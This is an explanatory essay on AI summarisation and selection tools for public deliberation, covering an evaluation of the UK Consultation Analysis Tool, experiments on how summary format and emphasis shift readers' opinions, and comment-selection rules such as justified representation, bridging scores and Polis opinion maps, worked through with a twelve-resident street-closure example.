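People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority. They may feel isolated while holding the most common view in the sample, or assume that everybody shares a view that is very rare. The researchers also grouped those who answered "I'm not sure" with the majority, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. A low score doesn't show whether a summary left a view out or mentioned it only briefly, which may be all it should get in a proportionate account.

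The instructions may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked the models for an overall summary, with percentages instead of numbers of people, and did not ask them to include rare views. The result shows what models do by default, and an organiser can at least ask them to include rare views.

### Whether speaking first helps

Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to the order of opinions as one of the biases of AI summaries. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, however, order made little difference to the news summaries.

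For debates, however, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that every model except GPT-5 showed some bias related to the order of speakers. Models can favour the beginning or the end of a long text and neglect the middle, so a summary could leave out a resident's point about wheelchair access made halfway through a meeting. One of the prompting strategies tested had no significant effect on this bias. Hierarchical summarisation, in which the model extracts points from smaller pieces and then combines them, reduced it.

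Organisers can test whether the order of contributions affects a summary by shuffling them, summarising them again and checking whether the same points survive. This works well for separate written comments but is riskier for a conversation, because "I agree with her, except about the vans" makes no sense before the remark it answers.

### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed the Consultation Analysis Tool, which analyses written responses to public consultations and has more safeguards for rare points. Respondents do not deliberate with one another, but the steps from splitting to review are much the same. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool had analysed about 200,000 responses.

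Language models read the responses in batches several times, in a different random order each time, and suggest themes. Another stage merges duplicates. The tool also keeps a list of "golden insights", points that few people raise but that may matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and add, reword, split or remove themes. Finally, several models label every response with the approved themes, and a label is kept only if most of the models agree.

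This majority vote reduces random errors. If three models each misread one response in ten, and do so independently, the majority will misread only 2.8% of responses. But the tool's models all came from Google's Gemini family, and related models probably misread some of the same responses. The developers had hoped to use the models' confidence to flag doubtful labels, but that confidence was near-total for every label, including those that human reviewers thought wrong.

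The evaluation tested the tool in two ways. In the blind tests, people and the tool analysed the same responses separately. In the live tests, officials started from the tool's work and changed what they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human-approved themes that the tool found | 75% (124 of 165) | 90% |
| Accuracy of its labels (F₁) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

F₁ combines the share of the correct labels that the tool found with the share of its own labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The live scores are higher, but the live and blind tests used different consultations, and some of the live tests also used improved versions of the tool. People who start from someone else's answer tend to leave much of it unchanged, as the Department for Transport acknowledges, so the blind scores are better evidence of what the tool can do without help.

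Mistakes at the theme stage carry over into the labels, because a model can't label a response correctly if the right theme is missing from the list. In the blind test of labelling, people had supplied the themes. The department's report cites an earlier experiment in which models labelled responses with model-generated themes, and the best F₁ was only 0.45. That experiment used different data and older models, so the comparison with 0.75 is rough.

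The tool can also overstate how many people raised a point. In the blind test, it found 90% of the labels people had given, but only 71% of its own labels matched theirs. These averages imply that if 100 responses mention a theme, the tool would report about 127. Officials said it sometimes "read too much between the lines" and occasionally got wrong whether a response was for or against something. The margin of error it gives with each count covers only chance variation in who responded, not mistakes in the labels.

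Human review is much more likely to catch common themes than rare ones. The department's guidance gives an example with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of responses. Reading 120 responses at random is enough to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme. But a point that only one person made has a 2.4% chance (120 in 5,000) of appearing in that sample, and a point made by 20 people has a 38% chance.

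The list of golden insights is meant partly to catch such points. In the live tests, the tool had found 90% of the insights on the officials' final list. But if the tool missed a rare point that wasn't in the sample either, the officials would probably never learn about it, and its absence would not lower the score.

#### Accuracy for different groups

The evaluation found no evidence that the tool was systematically less accurate for particular demographic groups. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reports that the tool was less accurate for some groups, which was the possibility the evaluation tested.

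The test compared the tool's labels with human labels for 3,612 responses from about 1,200 people, and examined whether accuracy varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents, by less than three percentage points. It was about one point lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

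The department says it cannot rule out bias. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they probably write English fairly well and are comfortable online. Only 11 were 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse separately. The test also covered only the labels, so it would not show whether the tool tends to miss themes that matter mainly to one group.

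### How human note-takers compare

Human note-takers can make nearly all the same mistakes. They mishear people, leave things out, combine distinct points and write up a sharp exchange as "a useful discussion". They also get tired, and for very large consultations officials sometimes read only a sample of the responses. In the blind test, half of the themes the tool suggested matched nothing on the human list. Some of these may have been invented or trivial, and others may have been themes that people had overlooked, but the evaluation doesn't distinguish between them.

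People also disagree about what a response means. The evaluation measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two analysts agree completely. On eight questions labelled by paid online workers, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than the workers agreed with one another. This supports the department's claim that the tool performs comparably to human experts, but paid online workers are a weak benchmark. The department's own researchers labelled responses independently of the tool for only one question. On that question, the researchers agreed with each other more (0.77) than the tool agreed with the human labels (0.60). That comparison used only 50 responses.

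The British government's Incubator for AI built a similar tool, Consult. In a test on plans to reform disability benefits, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that the reviewers agreed with the tool's labels more than they agreed with each other's. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes a Scottish test in which Consult's F₁ was 0.76 and its errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. That is reassuring about common concerns, but a ranking by frequency would hardly change if the tool missed a point that only one person made. The median review time was 23 seconds, presumably for each response. The reviewers started from the tool's labels, and in so little time they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

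Members of the public have no formal way to correct these labels. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a record from Britain's technology ministry, the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints about consultation responses in its own way. A note-taker at a meeting can ask the twelfth resident, "Have I got that right?", and software could ask too if organisers set it up that way.

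These evaluations compare people and AI on sorting written responses, which is only part of summarising a meeting. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) comes closer by comparing human and AI summaries of recorded conversations. The best models' summaries were more informative than people's first drafts, even after other people had edited those drafts once. People caught up after two to five further rounds of editing, depending on the model and on whether they worked from a transcript or the audio. The study measured only how informative the summaries were, so it doesn't show whether people or AI are more likely to leave out a lone objection. The repeated editing is also a demanding standard for human note-taking, since few councils would pay several people to edit one meeting's notes in turn.

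## What summaries do to the people who read them

A summary can pass every check against the transcript and still change how its readers vote. Suppose the page about the street closure does mention wheelchair access. The AI could put it in the first line or the last. It could write that 58% of the residents support the closure, or that some support it and others have concerns. All these versions are true, but readers could form quite different ideas of what the group thinks.

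Experiments on social media, search engines and online shopping have found that choices like these can change people's opinions. Most participants were new to the material, whereas the twelve residents heard the discussion themselves. Whether an effect would carry over to the residents depends on what causes it.

### Emphasis and position

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each person saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About a fifth of participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers told GPT-4o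 to cover only the benefits or only the harms, and the summaries contained nothing that wasn't in the results.

Participants then rated their attitude to the topic, how likely they were to act on it (by drinking raw milk, for example) and their support for a related policy. The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data. The table gives the shifts towards the summary's stance, in points on six-point scales.

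| Outcome | Benefits summary, compared with none | Harms summary, compared with none | Top of the page, compared with the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 for harms; no clear difference for benefits |
| Intention to act | 0.15, possibly chance | 0.35 | No clear difference |
| Policy support | 0.06, possibly chance | 0.34 | No clear difference |

The shifts in attitude mean that a typical person who saw a summary leaned further towards its stance than about 60% of those who saw none. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries moved all three outcomes, which is correct when both kinds of summary are tested together. Tested separately, only the harms summaries clearly moved intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds could itself be due to chance, so these results don't show that the harms summaries were more persuasive.

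New information can't easily explain these shifts, since everyone had the same facts on the page, and people spent about as long reading it with a summary as without one. The summary seems to have worked by making one side's results easier to take in. It was one-sided by design, whereas a fair summary would have covered both benefits and harms. The experiment therefore shows that true sentences can steer people when someone selects them to favour one side, but it is weaker evidence about summaries that try to be balanced.

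Benefits summaries had more effect on the attitudes of people who said they knew little about the topic or who trusted AI in general. Most residents know their own street better than the public knows the science of raw milk. But they may know much less about where the diverted traffic would go, so a summary could influence them more on that question.

Emphasis can also shift when nobody asks for it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is mostly reassuring about AI summaries of the news, but it also examines the exceptions, including 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all more negative than the originals. The extra negativity came mainly from skewed presentation of real facts rather than from invented ones. In one unusual case, a summary was more fearful because it reversed the order of events.

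That analysis did not test readers. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that did. The study suggests that AI summaries of history can subtly shift readers' political opinions even when the facts are accurate and the question is neutral. But Liu and Zhang (2026) found that although AI summaries of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo overstated how positive the posts were, the summaries alone did not significantly change public sentiment.

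### Percentages and paragraphs

The format of a summary matters as well as its content. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two formats in an experiment with 144 participants, who read simulated Reddit discussion threads with a summary shown before the comments. One format gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other was a short narrative of what they had argued. There were six threads, some civil and others toxic. GPT-4.5 generated the comments, which expressed strong, one-sided views.

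Participants who saw percentages moved further towards the majority view than people who read the comments alone. The narratives instead made polarised threads look balanced, and people changed their opinions less. With a sample of 144, the study is better evidence that such effects exist than of how large they are.

#### Conformity

People may follow a majority because they want its approval (normative influence) or because they think it knows something (informational influence). Normative influence can change what people say without changing what they believe. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which people in AI-simulated group chats often adjusted their stated opinions to match the dominant view. If the residents vote by raising their hands after reading "58% support closure", some of the shift toward closure could be normative,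 and a secret ballot might undo that part.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, analysed more than 6,000 Reddit threads in which users judged everyday moral dilemmas. After the platform revealed the most popular judgement, later users tended to diverge from it, although they usually stayed on the same broadly positive or negative side. The study didn't involve AI summaries. It also doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the majority judgement, because people who join a thread afterwards may do so because they disagree. Reddit users are also anonymous, so they have less to lose by standing out than residents who will see each other the next day.

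#### False balance

A narrative tends to give each side a sentence or two, whatever its size. "Some commenters want a ban, while others worry about the cost" could describe a thread that splits fifty-fifty or ninety-ten. The reader learns what both sides think but not how many people hold each view, so the majority has less influence. This would explain why Govers and colleagues found less opinion change with narratives.

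Less change is not necessarily worse, because participants who mistook a lopsided thread for a balanced one may still have been right not to let a one-sided crowd persuade them about the topic. False balance does more damage when the summary is meant to report what a group wants. If eleven residents supported the closure and one opposed it, "opinions were divided" would mislead the council.

The same feature protects minority views. A narrative can give the twelfth resident's point about wheelchair access a full sentence, as prominent as the case for cleaner air. A percentage display would show it as one resident in twelve or absorb it into "oppose". Adding the percentages to the narrative would correct the impression of balance but could bring back the pressure to conform, so an organiser choosing a format is partly choosing between these two risks.

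### When a majority is evidence

Conforming sounds like a failure of judgement, but the size of a majority can be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose the residents disagree about whether the shops could still get their deliveries. Seven think they could, four think they couldn't, and the twelfth has no view. Assume that each person is right 60% of the time, that they judged independently and that both answers were equally likely at the start. The odds that the seven are right are then

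(0.6 / 0.4)^(7 − 4) ≈ 3.4 to 1,

or a probability of about 77%. Someone who knew nothing about deliveries would be sensible to side with the seven.

Now suppose the seven all took their view from the same AI summary. Their agreement then counts as one opinion against four independent ones, so the exponent becomes 1 − 4 and the probability that the seven are right falls to about 23%. The display would read "64% agree" in both cases. It would also read "64% agree" if 700 people outnumbered 400, and on the first set of assumptions the 700 would almost certainly be right. A percentage alone doesn't show how many people answered or how they reached their views, and both affect how much weight it deserves.

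A majority is also better evidence on some questions than others. It can help settle whether the lorries would get through, but not how much a resident should value a quiet street compared with a short drive. The council may still want to know what most people prefer. And when one person knows something the others don't, as a wheelchair user's neighbour might, the number of people who disagree with her is weak evidence about whether she is right.

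A resident who sat through the meeting has already heard the seven supporters and their reasons. If the 58% figure moves her further toward their view, she may be counting the same people twice, or she may be correcting a mistaken impression of how many there were. Goglia and colleagues describe the "majority illusion", in which a view seems more common than it is because highly visible people hold it. If two talkative opponents had dominated the evening, she might have thought that most of the group opposed the closure.

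Govers and colleagues' result for percentages fits several of these explanations. Participants may have given in to social pressure, or learned from the display how lopsided the thread was and treated that as evidence. The researchers had created the majorities with a language model, so the size of a majority was not real evidence about the topic, but a participant who believed the commenters were real people could reasonably have thought it was. We can't call the conformity irrational without knowing why participants moved toward the majority.

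### Reading the summary instead of the discussion

A summary saves time because people can read it instead of the original. But they then miss whatever it leaves out, as well as any misrepresentations they could have caught by reading the original. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on how summaries affect conversation on simulated, interactive social media.

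People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, with no systematic rise in toxicity or negative feeling. They also engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues suggest that the summaries acted as anchors that shaped what people went on to discuss.

The improvement in comments and their similarity may partly have the same cause. A summary supplies well-organised arguments, and someone who repeats them will probably write a better comment than someone who starts from nothing. This helps people who find it hard to put a case into words, but a group could also sound more thoughtful while discussing a narrower range of points. Similar wording doesn't prove that beliefs changed, and lower engagement could mean that people had understood the thread and had nothing to add.

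Govers and colleagues found that a discussion's tone significantly affected people's willingness to join it, but neither of their formats did. The two results can both be right, because willingness to take part and actual participation are different measures.

In a deliberation with several rounds, the effect could build up. If the first summary omits wheelchair access and the residents spend the second round responding to that summary, the point is even less likely to appear in the next summary. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) shows a related process in simulations on social network data, where small AI biases in individual posts can grow into a much larger shift in average opinion. A meeting has fewer rounds and fewer people, and the twelfth resident can raise the point again.

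### Readers who heard the discussion

None of these experiments tested people who had first heard a live discussion and then read a summary of it. The closest evidence comes from a study of shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. Each person rated a product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers rewrote the summaries and selected the reviews so that each was clearly positive or negative.

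The estimates imply that the summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first.

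The residents are like the shoppers who read the reviews first, so a summary should influence them less than it would a stranger. They also have a stake in the street, and probably firmer opinions about it than they would have about a camera for a friend. But four short reviews are much easier to remember than two hours of talk. If the council sends out the summary a week later, the residents will have forgotten much of what their neighbours said, and the summary may be the first thing they read before the next session.

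Many participants in larger deliberations never heard most of the discussion. In Taiwan, each citizen sat in only one of many rooms, and most of the Camden residents who commented on the panel's results had not been on the panel. These readers usually see what other people said only in a summary, so the experiments with strangers apply to them more directly.

The table sets out which effects probably carry over. The last two columns are inferences from the experiments, not findings.

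| Effect | Main evidence | Readers who heard the discussion | Readers from another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a displayed majority | Govers and colleagues, with contrary evidence from Goglia and colleagues | Likely to remain, and perhaps stronger among neighbours | Likely to remain |
| False balance | Govers and colleagues | Weaker in a small group, where people can count the sides | Likely to remain |
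| Position | Xu and colleagues, for attitudes only; Wang and colleagues | Weaker while memory is fresh | Likely to remain |
| Substitution for the discussion | Heseltine and colleagues | Weak at first, stronger as people forget | Strong, unless they can read the transcript |

Letting people correct the summary helps with some of these effects more than others. The twelfth resident can easily show that her point is missing, but her complaint is weaker if the point appears in the last line, because the summary contains no mistake. If the summary gives an accurate percentage, she has nothing to correct. She would also have to object in front of people who have just read that most of the group disagrees with her.

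People may not object to a summary's influence because they don't notice it. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the sources by how helpful they were. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved them more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5% of cases. Helpful and influential don't mean quite the same thing, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, if the residents say after the vote that the summary made no difference to them, the organisers should not take that as proof that it didn't.

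## Ranking, selecting and comparing contributions

Unlike a summary, which rewords what people said, a selection passes on a few contributions in their original words. It can't misquote anyone, but it can still leave out a point, such as the one about wheelchairs. The twelve residents could read every comment about their street, but in larger discussions nobody reads everything. In an online consultation on ridesharing in Taiwan, people submitted 197 comments and the average participant voted on only 10.57 of them, about 5%, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022).

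Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, use the term "exposure problem" for the choice of what each person sees. They point out that people rarely notice what is missing, because no single list looks censored. A platform can show everyone the same ranking or send different contributions to different people. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes both approaches and treats what they should aim for as an open question.

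Each selection rule reflects a different answer to that question. An organiser who ranks comments by popularity assumes that the most popular ones should get the most attention, while one who looks for agreement between opposing camps assumes that attention should go to common ground. Most of these rules need only a table of votes and some arithmetic, so anyone with the table can check the result.

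### Three places on the screen

Suppose the residents have typed six statements, and the screen for the next round has room for three:

- The seven supporters approve three statements in favour of closure, about child safety, cleaner air and café tables.
- The four opponents approve two statements against it, about deliveries and about traffic on the next street.
- Only the twelfth resident approves the statement about wheelchair access.

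Ranking by total support puts safety, air and cafés on the screen, with seven approvals each, and five of the twelve residents see nothing they agree with. The same can happen to much larger minorities. In an example from *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, and every comment on the list comes from the first set.

Total support belongs to a family of rules that differ in how much credit a list earns for pleasing the same person twice. Let *a* be the number of statements on the list that a resident approves. Each resident adds the following to the list's score:

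- *a*, under total support
- 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*, under harmonic scoring (or 0 if *a* is 0)
- 1 if *a* is at least 1, and otherwise 0, under coverage

Grossi presents harmonic scoring as a way to make a list proportional and coverage as a way to make it diverse. In the street example, each of the three rules gives its highest score to a different list.

| List | Total support | Harmonic | Coverage |
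|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, air, cafés | 21 | 12.8 | 7 |
| Safety, air, deliveries | 18 | 14.5 | 11 |
| Safety, deliveries, wheelchair access | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Only the coverage rule selects the wheelchair point, because it gives no credit for a second statement representing the supporters. The drawback, as with a summary that counts positions instead of people, is that one resident gets as many places as seven, however far-fetched her concern. In a consultation with three places and hundreds of concerns raised by one person each, nearly all of those concerns would still be left out.

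Diversity can also mean covering the range of opinion instead of the number of people. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, define the distance *d* between two statements as the share of people who vote differently on them. The coverage gap of a list *X* is then the distance from the worst-covered omitted statement *p* to the nearest statement *q* on the list:

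gap(*X*) = max over *p* not in *X* of (min over *q* in *X* of *d*(*p*, *q*))

A smaller gap is better. The gap for safety, air and cafés is 11/12, because eleven residents vote differently on safety and deliveries. Replacing cafés with deliveries reduces the gap to 5/12, and the list that includes wheelchair access has a gap of zero.

This measure works less well for rare views, because votes are a crude guide to meaning. If two people in a room of 100 each raise a point that nobody else approves, the points differ by only two votes, so their distance is 0.02. The software would treat the points as near-duplicates even if one concerned wheelchairs and the other flooding.

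Order also matters because people may stop reading before the end. *Proportional Rankings* (2016) describes a ranking of 300 options by number of approvals in which half the population approves none of the first 100. It proposes that every top portion of a ranking, such as the first three or first thirty places, should be roughly proportional. If we add the street statements one at a time by harmonic scoring, deliveries rise from fourth place to second, while wheelchair access stays last.

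### A guarantee for groups of four

Justified representation sets a minimum that a list must meet, whatever else the organiser wants from it. With *n* people and *k* places, it protects every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some statement in common. At least one member of each such group must approve something on the list. In symbols, where *A*ᵢ is the set of statements that person *i* approves and *X* is the list:

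if |*G*| ≥ *n*/*k* and the members of *G* share an approved statement, then *A*ᵢ ∩ *X* ≠ ∅ for some *i* in *G*

In the street example, *n*/*k* is 12/3 = 4. The four opponents all approve the statement about deliveries, so a list of safety, air and cafés fails. It passes if deliveries replaces cafés. The wheelchair point could take the remaining place but isn't guaranteed it, because only one person supports it and a guarantee requires four. To guarantee a place for any single person's view, the list would need as many places as there are people.

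The opponents also lose their protection if just one of them goes home early. Eleven residents then remain, the threshold is 3.67, and the three remaining opponents fall below it.

The guarantee requires only that one member of each group approve something on the list. Suppose one of the four opponents also likes the statement about cleaner air. The original list of safety, air and cafés now meets the guarantee, even though the other three opponents still approve nothing on it.

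A second weakness is that the rule ignores how many places each side gets. If the twelfth resident joined the supporters, making eight against four, a list with one statement for closure and two against would pass. *Balanced* justified representation blocks this by assigning every person to one statement on the list, in numbers as equal as possible. A list fails if some group of at least *n*/*k* people share an approved statement but none of them approves the statement assigned to them. Writing ω(*i*) for the statement assigned to person *i*, this means that

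no group *G* with |*G*| ≥ *n*/*k* and a shared approved statement may have ω(*i*) ∉ *A*ᵢ for every *i* in *G*

Only four of the eight supporters can have the single statement for closure. The other four share a liking for another of their statements and have none of their own, so the list fails. (Hafid and colleagues write the condition more strictly, in a form that no list of three could meet on this street, but the procedure they test assigns people by approval in much this way.)

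#### Statements that everyone approves

Both versions count approval of a platitude as representation. Suppose someone adds "The council should keep residents informed", and all twelve residents approve it. A list containing that statement and the ones about cleaner air and café tables satisfies justified representation, because everyone approves something on it. It also satisfies the balanced version if we assign the new statement to the twelfth resident and three of the opponents. Even under harmonic scoring, this list now beats one that replaces the café statement with the one about deliveries, by 17.8 to 17.5. Adding a harmless statement has therefore removed every objection to the closure from the screen.

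Approving a statement doesn't show how much it matters to the participant. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a consensus should account for how salient the issues are, since people may widely approve of less relevant things. Organisers could ask participants to mark the statements they consider important, or they could set aside statements that nobody disputes before choosing the list.

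### Agreement across opposing groups

Bridging ranks a contribution by its support among people who usually disagree. Ranking by support across opposing groups is also known as *diverse approval*. It differs from majority support because a statement can please most of the room while one side rejects it entirely, as *Bridging Systems* (2023) stresses. A simple version scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least:

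bridging score = min over groups *g* of (approvals in *g* / members of *g*)

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the use of this measure with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Polis uses a product instead. For each opinion group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and then it multiplies the estimates:

Polis score = product over groups *g* of (agreements in *g* + 1) / (votes in *g* + 2)

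*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula and calls the result group-aware consensus, though others call it group-informed consensus. The added 1 and 2 prevent extreme estimates when there are only a few votes, and set the estimate at one half when there are none. Passes count as votes, so someone who declines to answer lowers the score.

The table shows both measures for the street, with the twelfth resident in neither group. Polis needs at least dozens of people, so a group this small can only illustrate the arithmetic.

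| Statement | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | Lowest approval rate | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street all week | 7 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Close it at weekends | 5 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| The council should keep residents informed | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.74 |
| The council counted the traffic in the school holidays | 1 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
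| Wheelchair users would lose access | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.02 |

For weekend closure, the Polis calculation is (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) × (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.44. Full closure has seven supporters, compared with eight for weekend closure, but scores only a third as much because all its support comes from one side. The four opponents count for as much as the seven supporters, which protects them from being outvoted.

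#### Dissent that only one side accepts

If the statement about the school holidays is true, it matters more than anything else in the table, because it undermines the traffic figures behind the plan. But most supporters reject it, perhaps because it hurts their case, and it scores 0.19. That is below the ½ × ½ = 0.25 given to a statement nobody has voted on. The platitude ranks first under both measures.

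Bridging can also serve a few moderates and leave out everyone else. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three comments are chosen for six people in two opposed groups. Bridging chooses three that appeal only to the same two people, one from each group. The other four like none of the chosen comments. Justified representation would protect them, because the remaining two people in each group agree with each other and are numerous enough to qualify.

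Defenders of bridging can reply that it buries only the dissent that one side refuses to accept. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, publishes corrections, many of which are unwelcome to somebody. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes an early version of the system under its original name. It reports survey evidence that the bridging algorithm was better than one without bridging at choosing notes that people with different political affiliations found helpful.

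In Taiwan's debate about Uber, pro- and anti-Uber groups both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Small and colleagues say a traditional poll with fixed questions might have missed this concrete demand. Bridging is therefore a reasonable way to find proposals that could pass, but a poor way to check whether the evidence for them is sound, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on which groups accept it.

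Agreeing with outsiders is harder for some groups than for others. *Bridging Systems* warns that some groups may punish members who engage with ideas outside the group's dogma, so those members may withhold approval they would otherwise give.

### Comparing the rules on real opinions

Revel and colleagues tested justified representation on comments about campus protests from two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, the survey platform that Camden later tried. For each of ten questions, they chose eight comments by total support, by bridging across left, centre and right, or with a classifier that scored the text for qualities such as nuance and respect. They then repeated each selection while requiring justified representation.

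The condition cut the share of people who approved nothing on the list from 18% to 5% under total support and from 15% to 4% under bridging. The best score without the condition was on average 1.05 times the score with it for total support and 1.06 times for bridging, so the lists lost only about 5% or 6% of their score. In theory, this ratio can be as high as *k* for bridging, which is 8 here. But if people fall into γ groups that each share an approved comment, it can't exceed *k*/(*k* − γ), or 1.33 with two groups. The small loss therefore depends on opinions that cluster.

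Even without the condition, the text classifier's lists satisfied justified representation on all ten questions, while the bridging lists did so on half. Revel and colleagues suggest that well-argued comments may appeal across more kinds of groups than the three political ones. Another possible explanation they give is that Remesh's predicted votes may favour longer comments, which the classifier also scores highly.

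#### The February 2026 comparison

Hafid and colleagues compared more rules on six questions from the same protest data, each with 105 to 307 participants. Two questions were controversial, meaning that five random opinions left more than 20% of people without one they approved. On the other four, that share was below 5%. The researchers tested total support, bridging, diversity, both kinds of justified representation and their own new rule, DiverseBJR, which adds a preference for dissimilar opinions to balanced justified representation.

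They measured how many people approved nothing on the list, overall and in the median political group. They also measured the coverage gap, the share of selected opinions that repeated one another, and consensus, defined as the bridging score of the best opinion selected. The table shows the general pattern for short lists on the controversial questions.

| Rule | People with an opinion they approve | Range of opinion covered | Repetition |
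|---|---|---|---|
| Total support | About as many as random choice, or fewer | Usually the narrowest | High |
| Bridging | More than total support, usually fewer than justified representation | Wider than total support | High |
| Diversity | Can beat both kinds of justified representation on medium-length lists | Usually the widest, by design | Lowest, by design |
| Justified representation (three versions) | Most | Wider than total support | Lower than total support and bridging |

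DiverseBJR usually did best on representation when the list had two or three places. The three versions of justified representation chose opinions with about as much consensus as those chosen by total support. Bridging chose the opinions with the most consensus, as it is designed to do. No rule did best on every measure, which was almost inevitable because nearly every measure had a rule in the test designed for it. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 mini to choose opinions, but left it out of the main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer than they had requested.

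Both studies used the same American data on one subject, so the evidence is narrower than two studies might suggest. Remesh had also predicted most of the votes in that data. Camden Council declined to use such predictions, and Grossi objects to them on democratic grounds because they attribute views to people who never expressed them.

Hafid and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on 174 British groups of five people who had all voted on one another's opinions. Justified representation again did well, although selecting by total support worked best when the list had only one place. The data didn't include political leanings, so the researchers couldn't test bridging. Both studies count a person as represented if they approved one selected comment, even a platitude. The researchers also applied the rules to old votes, so nobody deliberated with the resulting lists.

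Total support did no better than random choice, a result that deserves more attention. Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations in which AI agents submitted and voted on arguments. When every submission gave reasons, their published ranking rule covered no more of the available reasons than a random list. It did better than the random list when some submissions gave none, and it placed important reasons nearer the top.

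Random selection is easy to explain and gives a point raised by only one person some chance of being included. In the street example, three statements drawn at random from the original six would include the one about wheelchair access half the time. In a consultation with 200 comments, a random draw of three would include a given comment 1.5% of the time.

### Maps and side-by-side comparisons

An opinion map shows participants as points on a screen, with people who vote alike close together. Small and colleagues explain how Polis draws one:

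1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and removes anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
3. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions along which the votes vary most. These become the axes.
4. A correction moves people who have cast few votes outwards, because the filled gaps would otherwise pull them towards the centre.
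5. A clustering method, *k*-means, divides the points into two, three, four or five groups. Polis keeps the number that best separates them, once that number has come out best four times in a row.

In the Uber consultation, the map's first axis separated supporters of ridesharing from opponents and captured 22% of the variation in votes, while the second captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out nearly 72% of the variation, and two people who appear side by side on it may still differ on most of what it left out.

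Grossi questions most of these steps. Filling gaps with averages assigns people votes they never cast, and principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree data. *k*-means minimises the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups, so it may place a few people in a group whose centre is far from them. The software would have to put the twelfth resident with the supporters or the opponents, unless it gave her a group of her own.

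The software's random starting point seems to have little effect on how it groups people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of Polis conversations, reports that new random starts reproduced the grouping exactly in 97.8% of cases. But a stable grouping can still be only one of several reasonable ways to divide people. The study also notes that choosing the number of groups is difficult even in good conditions.

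The number of groups can change which statements count as common ground. Suppose two opponents worry about deliveries and two about traffic, and the residents vote on two compromises:

| Statement | Supporters | Delivery opponents | Traffic opponents | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let lorries in before 10 a.m. | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
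| Try the closure for a month | 5 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The lorries rank above the trial if the software treats the opponents as one group and below it if the software splits them, even though no resident has changed a vote. *Birdwatch* avoids this choice by placing people on a continuous scale of opinion, but someone still has to decide how many dimensions the scale needs.

#### Columns for each position

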